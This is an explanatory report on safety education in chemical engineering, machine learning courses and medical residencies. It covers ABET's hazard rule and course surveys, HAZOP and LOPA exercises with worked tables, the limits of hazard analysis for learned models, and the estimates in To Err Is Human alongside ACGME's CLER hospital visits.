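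The department does not require a dedicated process safety course but offers one as an elective, which about half of its students have taken recently. This is probably much more than the clause requires. Even so, those three fourth-year lectures cover reactive hazards along with three other kinds of hazard, and White lists the T2 explosion as a case study only in the elective.

AIChE has since proposed new chemical engineering criteria that would apply to reviews from 2027–28, and ABET's delegates were due to decide on them in the fall of 2026. The proposal lists seven areas that every curriculum must cover, including thermodynamics, separations and process control, but not process safety. It leaves the seven words on hazards unchanged in the design requirement.

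### How many departments require a course

Four surveys since 2006 give the share of departments that require a process safety course. Ford and colleagues ran the last one and collected the results of the others.

| Year | Departments that answered | Share with a required course | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | 21 |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | 29 |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% | 30 |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | 42 |

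The 2006 figure is higher than the one in the Board's T2 report, which said that a survey of 180 departments had found that only 11 percent required process safety education. Both figures come from the same survey, run by the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University, but the Board's seems to be a share of all 180 departments rather than of the 102 that answered. Twenty-one percent of 102 is about 21 departments, which is just under 12 percent of 180. The figures for electives fit the same explanation. Ford and colleagues report that 24 percent of respondents offered one, or about 24 departments, which is 13 percent of 180, the figure the Board gave.

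The Board seems to have counted the 78 departments that did not answer as having no course. Harding and colleagues report the center's 2012 survey both ways, with either kind of course at about 50 percent of respondents and 32 percent of all programs, so the center itself may have published both figures for 2006. The real share in 2006 was probably between 12 and 21 percent, and either figure is low enough to support the Board's argument.

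Programs can meet ABET's clause without a required course, and in 2023 the most common approach was to teach process safety only as part of other courses. Of the 95 institutions, 46 percent did this, 22 percent taught it only in a required course, and 22 percent did both. About one in ten reported neither. Some of those may be Canadian departments, which have a different accreditor, and others may cover hazards so briefly that the respondent did not count the coverage.

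Larger departments were more likely to do both, so the figures are a little higher when counted by student than by department. Of the graduating seniors at the surveyed institutions, 59 percent were in a department with a required course. The courses may also be getting longer. In 2014, 46 percent of the required courses with a reported length were worth three credit hours, a normal full course in the US. By 2023, 62 percent were worth three and another 5 percent were worth four.

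Departments that spread the material across other courses were less likely than departments with a dedicated course to expect any given skill of their students, and when they did, they tended to expect a lower level of it. Ford and colleagues had not anticipated this, since a department can set the same goals either way. One plausible reason is that when several professors each cover a little, nobody is responsible for the whole. This matters for the ABET clause because spreading the material is the easiest way for a department to comply.

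### Did the rule cause the rise?

The share of departments with a required course was already rising before the rule could have had much effect. It rose from 21 to 27 percent between 2006 and 2012, about one percentage point a year, and the 2012 survey came only months after ABET's vote. From 2012 to 2023 it rose about one and a half points a year, but the difference is small given that each survey had different respondents.

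The share of responding departments with a course rose most steeply between 2012 and 2014, from 27 to 37 percent, but the number with a course hardly changed, from about 29 to about 30. This part of the rise looks most like an effect of the rule, yet the number of departments that answered also fell, from 106 to 81. If the ones that stopped answering were those without a course, the share would have gone up without any department adding one. The timing also weakens the case for the rule as the cause. With ABET's six-year cycle, no more than about half of the departments would have had a review under the new clause by late 2014, although some may have acted before their reviews.

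Ford and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts for the 2023 survey, so departments with a required course were more likely to be in the sample. To allow for this, we can count every department that did not answer as having no course. The figures in Harding and colleagues imply about 165 programs in 2012. With that total, the share with a required course would be about 18 percent in 2012 and 2014 and about 25 percent in 2023, compared with 12 percent in 2006. These numbers are rough, partly because the 2023 survey included Canada, but the share still roughly doubles, so the rise is probably real.

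It is unclear whether the rule caused this, and required courses are a poor place to look because the rule doesn't call for them. Its effect should show up in what departments teach within existing courses. The 2006 and 2012 surveys had no question on that, so there is no overall figure from before the rule, only surveys of individual courses. In 2010, 25 percent of departments covered reactivity hazards in their kinetics courses, where students learn how fast reactions go. In 2020, 68 percent of kinetics courses covered them. This is the best evidence that teaching changed on the Board's main concern, although one figure counts departments and the other counts courses. Coverage fell in the introductory course on material and energy balances. In 2011, 64 percent of these courses included safety, health and environment as a topic, and ten years later fewer than half did.

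In the same decade, the Board also released a video about T2 in 2009, AIChE relaunched its online courses after 2016, and companies kept asking for graduates who knew process safety. Ford and colleagues note that process safety education has developed similarly in other parts of the world, where ABET does not accredit most departments. If so, some of the American rise would have happened without the rule. The rule probably mattered most to departments that were doing nothing, because it gave professors who wanted to teach hazards an argument their colleagues could not easily dismiss. It may have changed little besides paperwork at departments that already taught the subject.

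In a 2021 survey of readers of AIChE's magazine *Chemical Engineering Progress*, 40 percent reported no process safety education as undergraduates, and another 37 percent reported less than a semester. Seventy-seven percent felt they had not been taught enough. The survey did not separate recent graduates from people who graduated in the 1980s, so it can't show whether teaching improved after 2011. It does give some idea of how many working engineers trained before anyone required the subject.

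### The Board in late 2026

The Chemical Safety Board still exists, although President Trump has tried repeatedly to close it. His latest budget would eliminate its funding, according to the Board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. The magazine Safety+Health (2026) counts this as the sixth such attempt since 2017. Congress has refused each time so far, and it gave the Board $14 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027, a House subcommittee approved $8.2 million, about 41 percent less. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical companies' trade association, is among those lobbying to keep the agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

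The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that a stopgap law signed in September 2026 funds federal agencies until 11 December. The law presumably covers the Board too. In November the Board was still investigating a tank failure that had killed 11 workers at a mill in Washington State in May. *Nippon Dynawave Disaster Investigation Update*, from the local radio station KLOG, reports that the investigation will probably not end before spring 2027.

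ABET's clause would stay in force if the Board closed, but teaching would suffer because so many courses rely on the Board's accident videos. At Davis, the first-year students who write about an accident choose it from the Board's collection. Professors could keep using the existing videos, but no other organization is an obvious candidate to investigate new accidents and turn them into teaching material.

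## Hazard analysis exercises in the chemical engineering design course

ABET attached its clause on hazards to a requirement about design, so the capstone design course is a natural place to teach hazards. Instructors who do so often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which a consultant told T2 Laboratories it needed. The chemical industry has used HAZOP since the 1970s. A team goes through the drawing of a plant one section at a time, asks what would happen if that section did not behave as its designers intended, and records the answers in a table.

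### How students do a HAZOP

The best drawing to work from is a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows every pipe, valve, pump and instrument. Students divide it into sections called nodes, such as a single vessel or one pipe with the equipment on it. For each node, they write the design intent, a sentence or two on what the node should do, with numbers.

They then pair guide words with physical parameters to produce deviations such as "no flow" or "more pressure". Bagajewicz's *HAZOP Studies*, a set of slides for a design course at the University of Oklahoma, lists 11 guide words and 14 parameters. That gives 154 pairs for every node, though many, such as "reverse temperature", are meaningless. For each meaningful pair, students write down the deviation's possible causes and consequences, the safeguards already in the design, and the changes they would make.

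In an invented plant, a pump feeds raw material continuously into a reactor, where it reacts and gives off heat. Cooling water flows through a jacket around the reactor. The node is the water line. Its design intent is to supply 300 liters of water a minute at 20°C whenever the reaction is running, which holds the reactor at 150°C. A control valve adjusts the water flow according to the reactor's temperature. The reactor also has a high-temperature alarm and a relief valve.

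| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Water pump stops; control valve sticks shut; a worker leaves a hand valve closed after maintenance | Reactor heats up and the reaction may run away | Alarm; relief valve | Add a trip that stops the feed automatically; check that the relief valve could handle a runaway |
| Less flow | Scale narrows the pipe | Control valve opens further to compensate, which hides the problem until the valve is fully open | Alarm | Add a flow meter with a low-flow alarm |
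| More flow | Control valve sticks open | Reaction slows, unreacted material builds up, and it may all react at once when the reactor warms again | None | Add a low-temperature trip that stops the feed |
| Reverse flow | Pressure in the water main falls below the pressure in the jacket | Jacket drains; if the reactor wall leaks, chemicals get into the water main | None | Add a check valve, which lets water through in one direction only |
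| More temperature | Cooling tower fails on a hot day | Water removes less heat than the designers assumed | Alarm | Size the jacket for the warmest likely water |
| More pressure | A worker closes the jacket's outlet while the reactor is hot | Trapped water boils and may burst the jacket | None | Add a relief valve to the jacket |

"More flow" shows the value of HAZOP better than "no flow", which most students would think of without any method. Extra cooling sounds safe, so few people would worry about it unprompted.

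### Adding numbers

A HAZOP shows what could go wrong but not how often. Engineers estimate that with a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They start with how often the initial fault happens and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

accident rate = rate of the initial fault × probability that safeguard 1 fails × probability that safeguard 2 fails × ...

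Suppose the cooling water stops once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond to the alarm in time one time in 10, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. An accident then happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Suppose the automatic trip from the table's first row is then added, and it fails one time in 10.

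| Design | Calculation | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and relief valve | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| Alarm, relief valve and independent trip | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 100,000 years |
| The same, but the alarm and trip share a sensor that is dead one time in 20 | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 20,000 years at best |
| Alarm and independent trip, with a relief valve too small for a runaway | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 | 1,000 years |

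If each reactor has an accident once in 10,000 years on average, a company with 500 such reactors would expect one every 20 years. With the independent trip, it would expect one every 200 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, which students can easily miss. If the trip and the alarm read the same sensor, a dead sensor disables both, and most of the trip's benefit is lost. The bottom row shows the effect of counting a safeguard that would not work. A student who copies "relief valve" from the drawing into the table without checking its size would report a rate 100 times too low.

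### Why the exercise belongs in the capstone

In the capstone, the hazard analysis can change the design that students hand in for a grade. If they decide on an automatic trip, they have to draw it in, choose its sensor and add its cost to the estimate. If the jacket is too small for warm water, they have to resize it. In a lecture course, a student can write "add a check valve" without having to revise a design.

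*Techniques for Including Chemical Process Safety and Environmental Compliance* (Alexander and Amaya, 2021) describes how Texas A&M University-Kingsville uses hazard analysis exercises in its design course. Some years earlier, an ABET reviewer had told the department to strengthen its process safety teaching, which gave it an extra reason to act. Examples of a review prompting a department in this way rarely become public.

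Students at Kingsville get little process safety before the capstone. In its second semester, each student writes a 500-word memo on the chemical hazards of the team's own plant, and another that presents a HAZOP of one unit in that plant. Teams can fill in the HAZOP table together, but each student writes alone. The team then has to include this material in its final design report. Students also watch a Chemical Safety Board video and fill in one row of a HAZOP table for the accident.

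The instructors found that many students who had only heard a lecture did not understand how each column of the table leads to the next, so they added an ungraded workshop in which each group analyzes a reactor or distillation tower from the textbook. Students in the workshop can't write "have operator check" as an action. This is a good rule, because the phrase fits almost any row and lets students avoid changing the design.

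The published evidence that the course works is weak. Average marks for the technical content of the writing assignments, which also covered environmental waste, rose from 83.0 in 2018 to 89.6 in 2020. The course's score on the ABET outcome that includes safety, along with cultural and economic factors, rose from 2.82 out of 4 in 2017 to 3.36 in 2020. Alexander and Amaya take the rising scores as a sign that the approach is effective. But the scores come from the course's own grading, there was no comparison group, and the department had not tested students before and after the course. On the Kirkpatrick scale, these scores are level 2 evidence at most.

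Alexander and Amaya report in their abstract that students did well on quizzes, but that safety was sometimes "given short shrift" in the final design report. They attribute this to students caring more about the main results of their project. This weakens the argument for the capstone. If safety carries few marks in the final report, students can reasonably treat it as an appendix, and the HAZOP then changes nothing in the design.

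*Pedagogical Framework for HAZOP Education Developed By an Academia-Industry Partnership* (2024) describes an exercise at Ohio State University. An engineer from the consulting firm Kenexis played the expert, and groups of students had to complete the HAZOP of one node by asking him good questions. Later, each student analyzed a different node alone. The instructors measured the results through quizzes and students' own reports of their confidence, but their summary gives no scores. Student ratings would be a poor substitute for those scores, because students can misjudge how much they have learned. The instructors cite a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, in which physics students learned more from active classes but felt they had learned less, and say that their own students' feedback showed a similar bias.

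### How common it is, and what gets in the way

*How We Teach*, by Ford, Cole and colleagues, reports that 97 percent of departments covered process safety in the capstone, based on a 2022 survey with responses from 58 US institutions. That figure includes light coverage, and at least a little over half of the departments reported covering it in depth. Only 20 respondents gave exams, and fewer graded a hazard analysis, so probably no more than about a third of the departments graded one.

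The same survey helps explain why. Departments were about three times as likely to require a process flow diagram as a piping and instrumentation diagram. A flow diagram shows the main equipment and what flows between it but not the valves, so a student who has only that diagram will find it hard to say which valve might stick. Instructors can't easily borrow a more detailed drawing, because real industrial diagrams are hard to get.

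Lack of time was a more common complaint. In the 2023 survey, 24 respondents without a dedicated process safety course said it was hard to fit the subject in, and nine of them mentioned the capstone. One called it the most sensible place for process safety but "already super crowded". Instructors at Kingsville considered requiring SAChE's online modules but worried about the workload in a course that already took more time than its credit hours suggested.

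Other respondents thought that students lacked the experience to do the exercise well. One said that students often could not name any cause for the flow in a pipe to reverse, partly because they learn Bernoulli's equation, which relates pressure and speed in a moving fluid, without discussing how a flow might reverse. The causes are easy to understand once explained. Water flows toward lower pressure, so if a burst main or a stopped pump lowers the pressure at the supply end, the water flows backward. An instructor could teach a dozen such causes in an hour, but students would still be unlikely to think of one they had not been taught.

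### Judgment or form-filling?

A student can complete a HAZOP table without understanding the plant. Another respondent in 2023 said that students practiced HAZOP and LOPA but lacked the background to "really understand the cause and effect principles involved". *A HAZOP Teaching Module and Verification Strategy* describes a capstone exercise in which some students filled in the tables alone, although HAZOP is supposed to be a group discussion. The module treats this as academic misconduct and detects it with a statistical test of word frequencies in the tables. An instructor who needs such a test probably cannot easily tell from reading a table whether students discussed it.

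Student teams also lack most of what makes an industrial HAZOP useful. A company's team normally includes people who have run or maintained similar equipment, whereas a capstone team averages four students who have taken the same courses. Their plant usually exists only on paper, so they have no operator to ask. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), even the results of professional HAZOPs depend greatly on the analyst's ability and how well the team works together.

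The form still has some value for beginners, because it makes them ask questions that they would otherwise skip. At T2, a "no flow" row would have made the engineers consider a loss of cooling. But they did not know that a second, more violent reaction existed, so they might well have listed the rupture disk as a safeguard and thought the row complete. A HAZOP would have helped only if somebody had been uncertain enough to write "test this" in the last column.

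A classroom HAZOP probably teaches students the habit of asking what could go wrong, and some judgment if the instructor pushes for it. Instructors could test that judgment more directly than by grading a full table, for example by removing a safeguard from a drawing to see who notices, or by asking each student which row worries them most and why.

### The nearest exercise in machine learning

Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production covers building software products around models. One of its lectures, *Safety*, aims to teach students to apply hazard analysis and understand its limitations. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, distinct from reliability. A product with an unreliable model can be safe if it has good safeguards, so a model's accuracy is weak evidence about safety. In one exercise, groups consider a service that transcribes the diagnoses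 and prescriptions that doctors dictate. They discuss what could go wrong, which deviations worry them, and how to make the system more robust.

Students also learn fault tree analysis. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that this method starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, joined by logical operators such as AND and OR. In the transcription service, a wrong dose reaches the pharmacy if the model gets the dose wrong AND the doctor signs without noticing. If the model gets one dose in 500 wrong and doctors miss one error in 20, one prescription in 10,000 goes out wrong, provided the two failures are independent. As in the reactor, they may not be. Doctors are more likely to miss an error that sounds plausible, such as 50 milligrams for 15, and those may be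 the errors that a good speech model tends to make.

Guide words can work on machine learning systems too. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied them to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find its dock. They treated the link from the camera to the model as a node, much like a pipe. Three of their guide words give these rows:

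| Guide word | Cause | Consequence | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The camera briefly stops sending data | The vehicle takes no action and drifts off course in the current | Acoustic guidance as a second way to navigate; a route planned in advance |
| Part of | Some of the camera's data is corrupted | The vehicle follows an erratic path | A camera that copes better with the conditions |
| Wrong | Hardware breaks down, or information arrives late or conflicts | The vehicle loses communication | A hardware monitor; keeping a safe distance when uncertain |

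Qi and colleagues added "wrong" and several other guide words to the usual HAZOP list, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

### Where the method strains

The rows about the camera are as useful as the ones about cooling water because a camera, like a pump, can visibly stop working. They don't cover a model that receives a clear picture and fails to recognize the dock. To address that failure, Qi and colleagues analyzed how people had built the model and then the layers inside it, but the results are vaguer. One of their remedies for mislabeled training data is to keep the model's reliability on critical objects above "X", with no value given. This amounts to telling developers to build a good enough model, and it has the same weakness as "have operator check".

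A deeper difficulty is that HAZOP looks for departures from the design intent, and a learned model may have no written design intent. Dietterich (2025) points out in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that developers have no explicit specification of correct behavior, though they can detect bad behavior.

In *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, McDermid and Jia (2020) rebuilt a published model that recommended treatment for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, including doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. The model recommended a sudden major change of dose for 35 percent of patients, whereas clinicians had made such a change for 2.6 percent. These changes can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. No component had failed, and the model chose each dose from ranges based on real treatment. A student who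 applied "more" and "less" to a single dose could have found nothing wrong, because the danger lay in the change from one dose to the next. McDermid and Jia found it by comparing the model with clinicians and knowing that sudden changes matter. A student could add "rate of change" to the list of parameters, but only after realizing that it was important. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* acknowledges that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field.

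The number of possible hazards is another problem. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analyzed a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how people and software control a system. Its checklist resembles guide words in that it covers control actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short. With help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, they found 1,159 hazards to 20 groups of people and merged the hazards into 50. Generating the list of hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

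Hong and colleagues see this as a way to make hazard analysis practical for developers, who rarely do it because it takes time and expertise. It also means that a completed table is now very weak evidence that a student has thought about the hazards. Deciding which hazards matter is still hard. The 50 hazards included the chatbot recommending a trail in dangerous conditions, but the team chose three others to illustrate the design of controls: poor personalization, a lack of monitoring, and users being unable to withdraw consent.

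Students can shorten the list of hazards by analyzing a smaller part of the system at a time. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) suggests drawing the boundary of the analysis around parts that the designers have some control over. For example, if students analyze only how the training data is prepared, one hazard is that nobody has anonymized the data, which they can check and fix.

LOPA is harder to transfer to machine learning than HAZOP. The reactor calculation relied on faults happening at random, so a water pump was no more likely to stop when the alarm was broken. People who misuse a model, however, can search for its weak points. If a filter misses one harmful request in 100, somebody who tries 100 wordings has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, even if each attempt is independent. Failure rates measured in testing may also not hold after deployment. Dietterich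 notes that the statistical guarantees of learning theory hold only for inputs like the training data, and that errors can be arbitrarily large if real use concentrates on cases that the data covered poorly.

These problems are worst for general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that people use for tasks ranging from homework to legal advice. Safety engineers normally begin by defining the conditions in which a system will operate. Dietterich says that general-purpose AI has no such definition outside narrow applications, and that frequent changes in the technology alter what it can do and what harm it could cause. A class could spend a whole semester filling in tables for a general chatbot and not finish. Carnegie Mellon's transcription service suits an exercise better because students can say what it is for, who relies on it, and what a wrong output would do.

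## To Err Is Human and the inspection of US medical residencies

Engineering students practice hazard analysis on plants that mostly exist on paper, while medical residents learn by treating real patients, often at night when the senior doctor is at home. What residents learn about safety therefore depends on the hospital as well as on the teaching. ACGME, which accredits US residencies, wrote safety into its rules for programs. For 13 years, until 2025, it also sent visitors into hospitals to ask how safety worked there.

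### What the Institute of Medicine claimed in 1999

The Institute of Medicine, a private nonprofit that advised the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human* in 1999. The report estimated that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people in American hospitals each year. Even the lower estimate was higher than the report's figures for yearly deaths from motor vehicle accidents (43,458), breast cancer (42,297) or AIDS (16,516).

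The committee defined an error as either failing to carry out a plan as intended or choosing the wrong plan. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial makes the first kind of error, and a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a virus makes the second. A patient's first allergic reaction to a drug is usually neither, because nobody could have known about the allergy.

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* opens its summary with three patients. Willie King had the wrong leg amputated. Ben Kolb, aged eight, died in minor surgery after a drug mix-up. Betsy Lehman, a health reporter at the *Boston Globe*, died of a chemotherapy overdose. The doctor who wrote Lehman's order had put the total dose for four days as the dose for each day, and pharmacists and nurses carried it out. A hospital could discipline the doctor, but the next tired doctor might make the same mistake. Pharmacy software that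 blocks any dose above a safe maximum stops the error no matter who is on duty.

The main argument of *To Err Is Human*, in the Institute of Medicine's summary, was that "good people are working in bad systems that need to be made safer". This changed more for teachers than the death toll did. If errors come from systems rather than careless individuals, a residency has to produce careful doctors who also know how to report a near miss, work out why it happened, and get an order form changed.

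### How the committee got its numbers, and who disputed them

Nobody had counted these deaths nationally. The committee used two earlier studies in which physicians read samples of hospital records and judged whether treatment, as opposed to disease, had injured the patient. In the larger one, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, they read about 30,000 records from New York hospitals for 1984. They found such injuries in 3.7 percent of admissions, and 13.6 percent of the injuries led to death. The committee treated 58 percent of injuries as preventable and applied these rates to the 33.6 million US hospital admissions of 1997:

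33,600,000 × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000 deaths

The figure of 44,000 came from a study of hospitals in Colorado and Utah in 1992. Reviewers found injuries in 2.9 percent of admissions, and 6.6 percent of those injuries were fatal.

Clement McDonald and two colleagues objected in 2000 that the patients who died were often very ill, and that without a comparison group nobody could say how many would have died anyway. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested this in 2001 by asking physicians to review 111 deaths at Veterans Affairs hospitals. The reviewers thought better care might have prevented about 23 percent of the deaths, and probably or definitely would have prevented 6 percent. But they estimated that with better care only 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived another three months or more in good cognitive health. Reviewers often disagreed about the same patient.

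The New York researchers disagreed about the estimate. Troyen Brennan, who led the study's first report, complained that the physicians who read the records had never judged whether an error caused an injury. His colleague Lucian Leape, who sat on the Institute's committee, defended the figures and argued that they were more likely to be too low, because hospital staff don't write down every mistake and the committee had left out deaths outside hospitals.

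More recent estimates are lower. In 2020 Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues pooled several studies of hospital deaths and estimated that about 22,000 deaths a year in the US are preventable, roughly 7,000 of them among patients who could have expected to live more than three months. Much of the disagreement is about which deaths to count. Some definitions include a patient with days to live who dies a day early because of a drug error, while others give that death little weight. The figure of 98,000 is probably much too high as a count of people who would otherwise have gone home and recovered.

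The estimate still drew the attention the committee wanted. In a short review of *To Err Is Human* on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, the reviewer says the report was essential in getting medical mistakes onto the public and professional agenda, "whether one believes these numbers or not". The reviewer also repeats the popular comparison with a jumbo jet crash a day, but only the upper figure, about 268 deaths a day, comes near to filling the plane. The lower figure is about 120.

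### What the committee asked of education

The committee recommended that professional societies write a patient safety curriculum and press for its adoption in training and certification. It also recommended that licensing bodies periodically re-examine doctors and nurses, including on safety practices, and that hospitals train their staff in teams, using simulation where possible. Like the Chemical Safety Board after the T2 explosion, the committee had no power to enforce its recommendations.

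ACGME was well placed to act on the report because it had begun rewriting its requirements in 1998, a year before the report came out. The report probably made this work more urgent and gave ACGME terms for describing it.

### Six competencies, two of them about safety

ACGME accredits about 12,000 programs with roughly 164,000 residents and fellows. ("Residents" below includes fellows, who have finished residency and are training in a subspecialty.) ACGME used to look mainly at what a program offered, such as lectures and the right mix of cases. Under the new approach, programs had to show that residents were competent in six areas: patient care, medical knowledge, communication, professionalism, practice-based learning and improvement, and systems-based practice.

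Practice-based learning is about a doctor's own work. A resident might pull the records of her last 50 patients with diabetes, find that 18 had not had a kidney test in the past year, change how she orders the test, and count again six months later. Systems-based practice is about the organization around the doctor. The same resident might find that the clinic's reminders about kidney tests reach no one because the software sends them to a doctor who left last year.

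Safety is only part of either competency. Under systems-based practice, ACGME includes tools that promote patient safety and the disclosure of safety events to patients. It also includes coordination of care, cost awareness and health care finance, so a program could give most of its attention to cost and finance.

Program directors found these two competencies hard to assess. Examiners can test knowledge of anatomy at any time, but safety events are unpredictable, and often nobody senior is watching. The result also depends on other people. If a resident correctly reports a faulty infusion pump and the purchasing department ignores her, it is unclear what mark she should get. Many of the faculty who give the marks never learned the subject themselves. In 2009 Stephen Lurie and colleagues reviewed the published research and found no evidence that existing tools could measure the six competencies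 separately. Supervisors who think well of a resident probably give high marks for everything.

In 2013, ACGME introduced a set of scales called milestones. A committee of at least three faculty members reviews each resident against them at least twice a year. Many specialties use a five-level scale for patient safety. A resident at the lowest level knows the common types of safety event, one at the middle level takes part in analyzing an event, and one at the top level works with teams to change the system. This gives supervisors something specific to look for. They can't honestly award the middle level if the hospital never lets residents take part in an analysis, so the milestones allow simulated ones.

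### Who visited the hospitals, and what they asked

ACGME launched the Clinical Learning Environment Review (CLER) in late 2012 as part of a broader overhaul of accreditation (Weiss, Wagner and colleagues, 2013, *Advances in the ACGME Clinical Learning Environment Review (CLER) Program*). *Detailed Findings from the CLER National Report of Findings 2016* (Wagner, Koh and colleagues, 2016) reports that by 2015 CLER teams had visited sites for 297 of the institutions that sponsor residencies. The fourth and last round ran from June 2022 to March 2025. By then there were 791 such institutions, so ACGME visited a random sample of 181.

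Koh, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *CLER National Report of Findings 2025*, describe how a visit worked. The hospital got as little as ten working days' notice, so that the visitors would see close to normal conditions. A team of two to four people, led by an ACGME employee, stayed two or three days. The team met the chief executive, then the hospital's safety and quality leaders, then residents, faculty, program directors and others in separate groups. In the last round of visits, teams held most of these meetings by video.

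ACGME took some care to get candid answers. Residents elected the colleagues who would attend their meeting, and chief residents could not attend. Program directors could not sit in on the faculty meeting. The residents answered 36 multiple-choice questions anonymously through an electronic system and 18 open questions aloud. The team asked whether they had seen a patient harmed or nearly harmed, who had filed the report, whether they had heard the outcome, and whether they had ever helped investigate such an event. In the meetings with safety leaders, the team asked whether the hospital tracked reports from residents, who led its investigations, and whether patients knew they could report an event themselves.

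Members of the team then walked the wards for an hour or two at a time, guided by a resident, and questioned the nurses, pharmacists and residents they met. They used these conversations to check what people had said in the meetings. At the end they gave the chief executive a spoken report, and a longer written one followed six to eight weeks later.

The findings did not affect accreditation, and ACGME attached no penalty to them. It wanted to start conversations and let hospitals fix their own problems. An institution did have to complete the visit, and its chief executive and head of residency training had to attend the opening and closing meetings. ACGME also published a guide to what a good training hospital looks like. The latest version, Ritenour and Weiss's *CLER Pathways to Excellence, Version 3.0*, describes its contents as "expectations rather than requirements".

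### What they found

In the last round, the teams interviewed 4,188 residents in groups. Seventy-two percent had experienced a harmful event, a near miss or an unsafe condition at their hospital. Of every 100 of those residents, about 56 had filed a report themselves, 25 had left it to a supervising physician, 9 had left it to a nurse or medical assistant, and 10 had chosen not to report. Of the 90 who had filed or left it to someone else, about 35 had heard the outcome.

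ACGME also compared hospitals that it had visited in all four rounds. The first four rows of the table give the median percentage of residents across 96 hospitals, and the last row gives the percentage of hospitals in a group of 81.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed a report after experiencing an event | 48.2 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| Heard the outcome of a report | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 36.0 |
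| Took part in an investigation with other professions (third year and above) | 40.0 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 61.1 |
| Did an improvement project linked to the hospital's goals (of those who did a project) | 55.6 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 42.9 |
| Hospitals that track the number of reports from residents | 30.9 | 79.0 | 76.5 | 90.1 |

Tracking improved the most, and it is also probably the cheapest item on the list, since a hospital may only need to add a field to its reporting software. Residents became a little more likely to file reports and much less likely to hear back. Residents who hear nothing may well conclude that reporting is just paperwork. On the wards, residents, nurses and other staff told the visitors that they strongly wanted to know what had changed as a result of their reports.

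The jump in investigations would be the best news in the table, but the true figure is probably well below 61 percent. As late as the *CLER National Report of Findings 2021*, ACGME had seen no improvement on this over three rounds. In the last round, many of the residents whom the teams met on the wards said they had never taken part in an investigation. Others seemed to have counted morbidity and mortality conferences, where the doctors of a department discuss a case that went badly. These conferences usually involve no other professions and produce no plan that anyone follows up.

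Senior doctors were more positive than residents. Almost 92 percent of faculty agreed that the safety events their hospital analyzed consistently led to lasting improvements in care, but 42 percent of residents knew the results of any investigation. Faculty may have seen improvements that nobody mentioned to the residents, and they may also have judged their hospital generously.

ACGME ran the visits and wrote the reports, so it was in effect evaluating its own program, although it did publish the declines. The data are self-reported, and the resident figures for the last round come from group interviews with an average of about 23 residents per hospital. Koh and colleagues warn that their findings do not establish cause and effect, and nobody followed a comparable group of teaching hospitals that had no visits. The last round also began as hospitals were recovering from COVID-19, and many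 had let their safety work lapse. Even a clear rise in reporting would not show that fewer patients were harmed.

### A rule for the program or a visit to the hospital

Suppose a resident notices that the ward stores two similar-looking vials side by side. She files a report, the hospital's safety office reads it, the pharmacy moves one of the vials, and somebody tells her. ACGME's program requirements mainly affect the reporting step. A program director can teach residents to file reports and require them to do so, but she usually can't order the safety office to read the reports or the pharmacy to move a vial. Changing those steps requires talking to the people who run the hospital, and CLER had ACGME meet with them.

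Visiting the hospital alone would not be enough, because the residency program controls the residents' time. Koh and colleagues report that hospital quality leaders sometimes hesitated to involve residents in improvement work because they thought they couldn't interfere with training schedules, or because faculty and program directors resisted.

ACGME also could not realistically require every resident to join a formal investigation, because most teaching hospitals have far more residents than formal investigations in a year. Koh and colleagues suggest using near misses instead, since many hospitals receive hundreds or thousands of near-miss reports a year and these events are easier to discuss openly because nobody was hurt. But only about 20 percent of residents in the last round had ever reported a near miss at their hospital.

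The main argument for visits without penalties is that they encourage honesty. Residents need their program to stay accredited, so they have a strong reason to hide problems if their answers could threaten its accreditation. ACGME's limit of 80 working hours a week does carry penalties, and in a 2013 national survey by Brian Drolet and colleagues, around four in ten residents admitted to misreporting their hours. CLER's visitors, by contrast, heard many answers that reflected badly on hospitals and residents. In each of the last three rounds, more than 40 percent of residents at the typical hospital said they would "power through" to the end of a shift if impaired by fatigue, instead of calling for backup.

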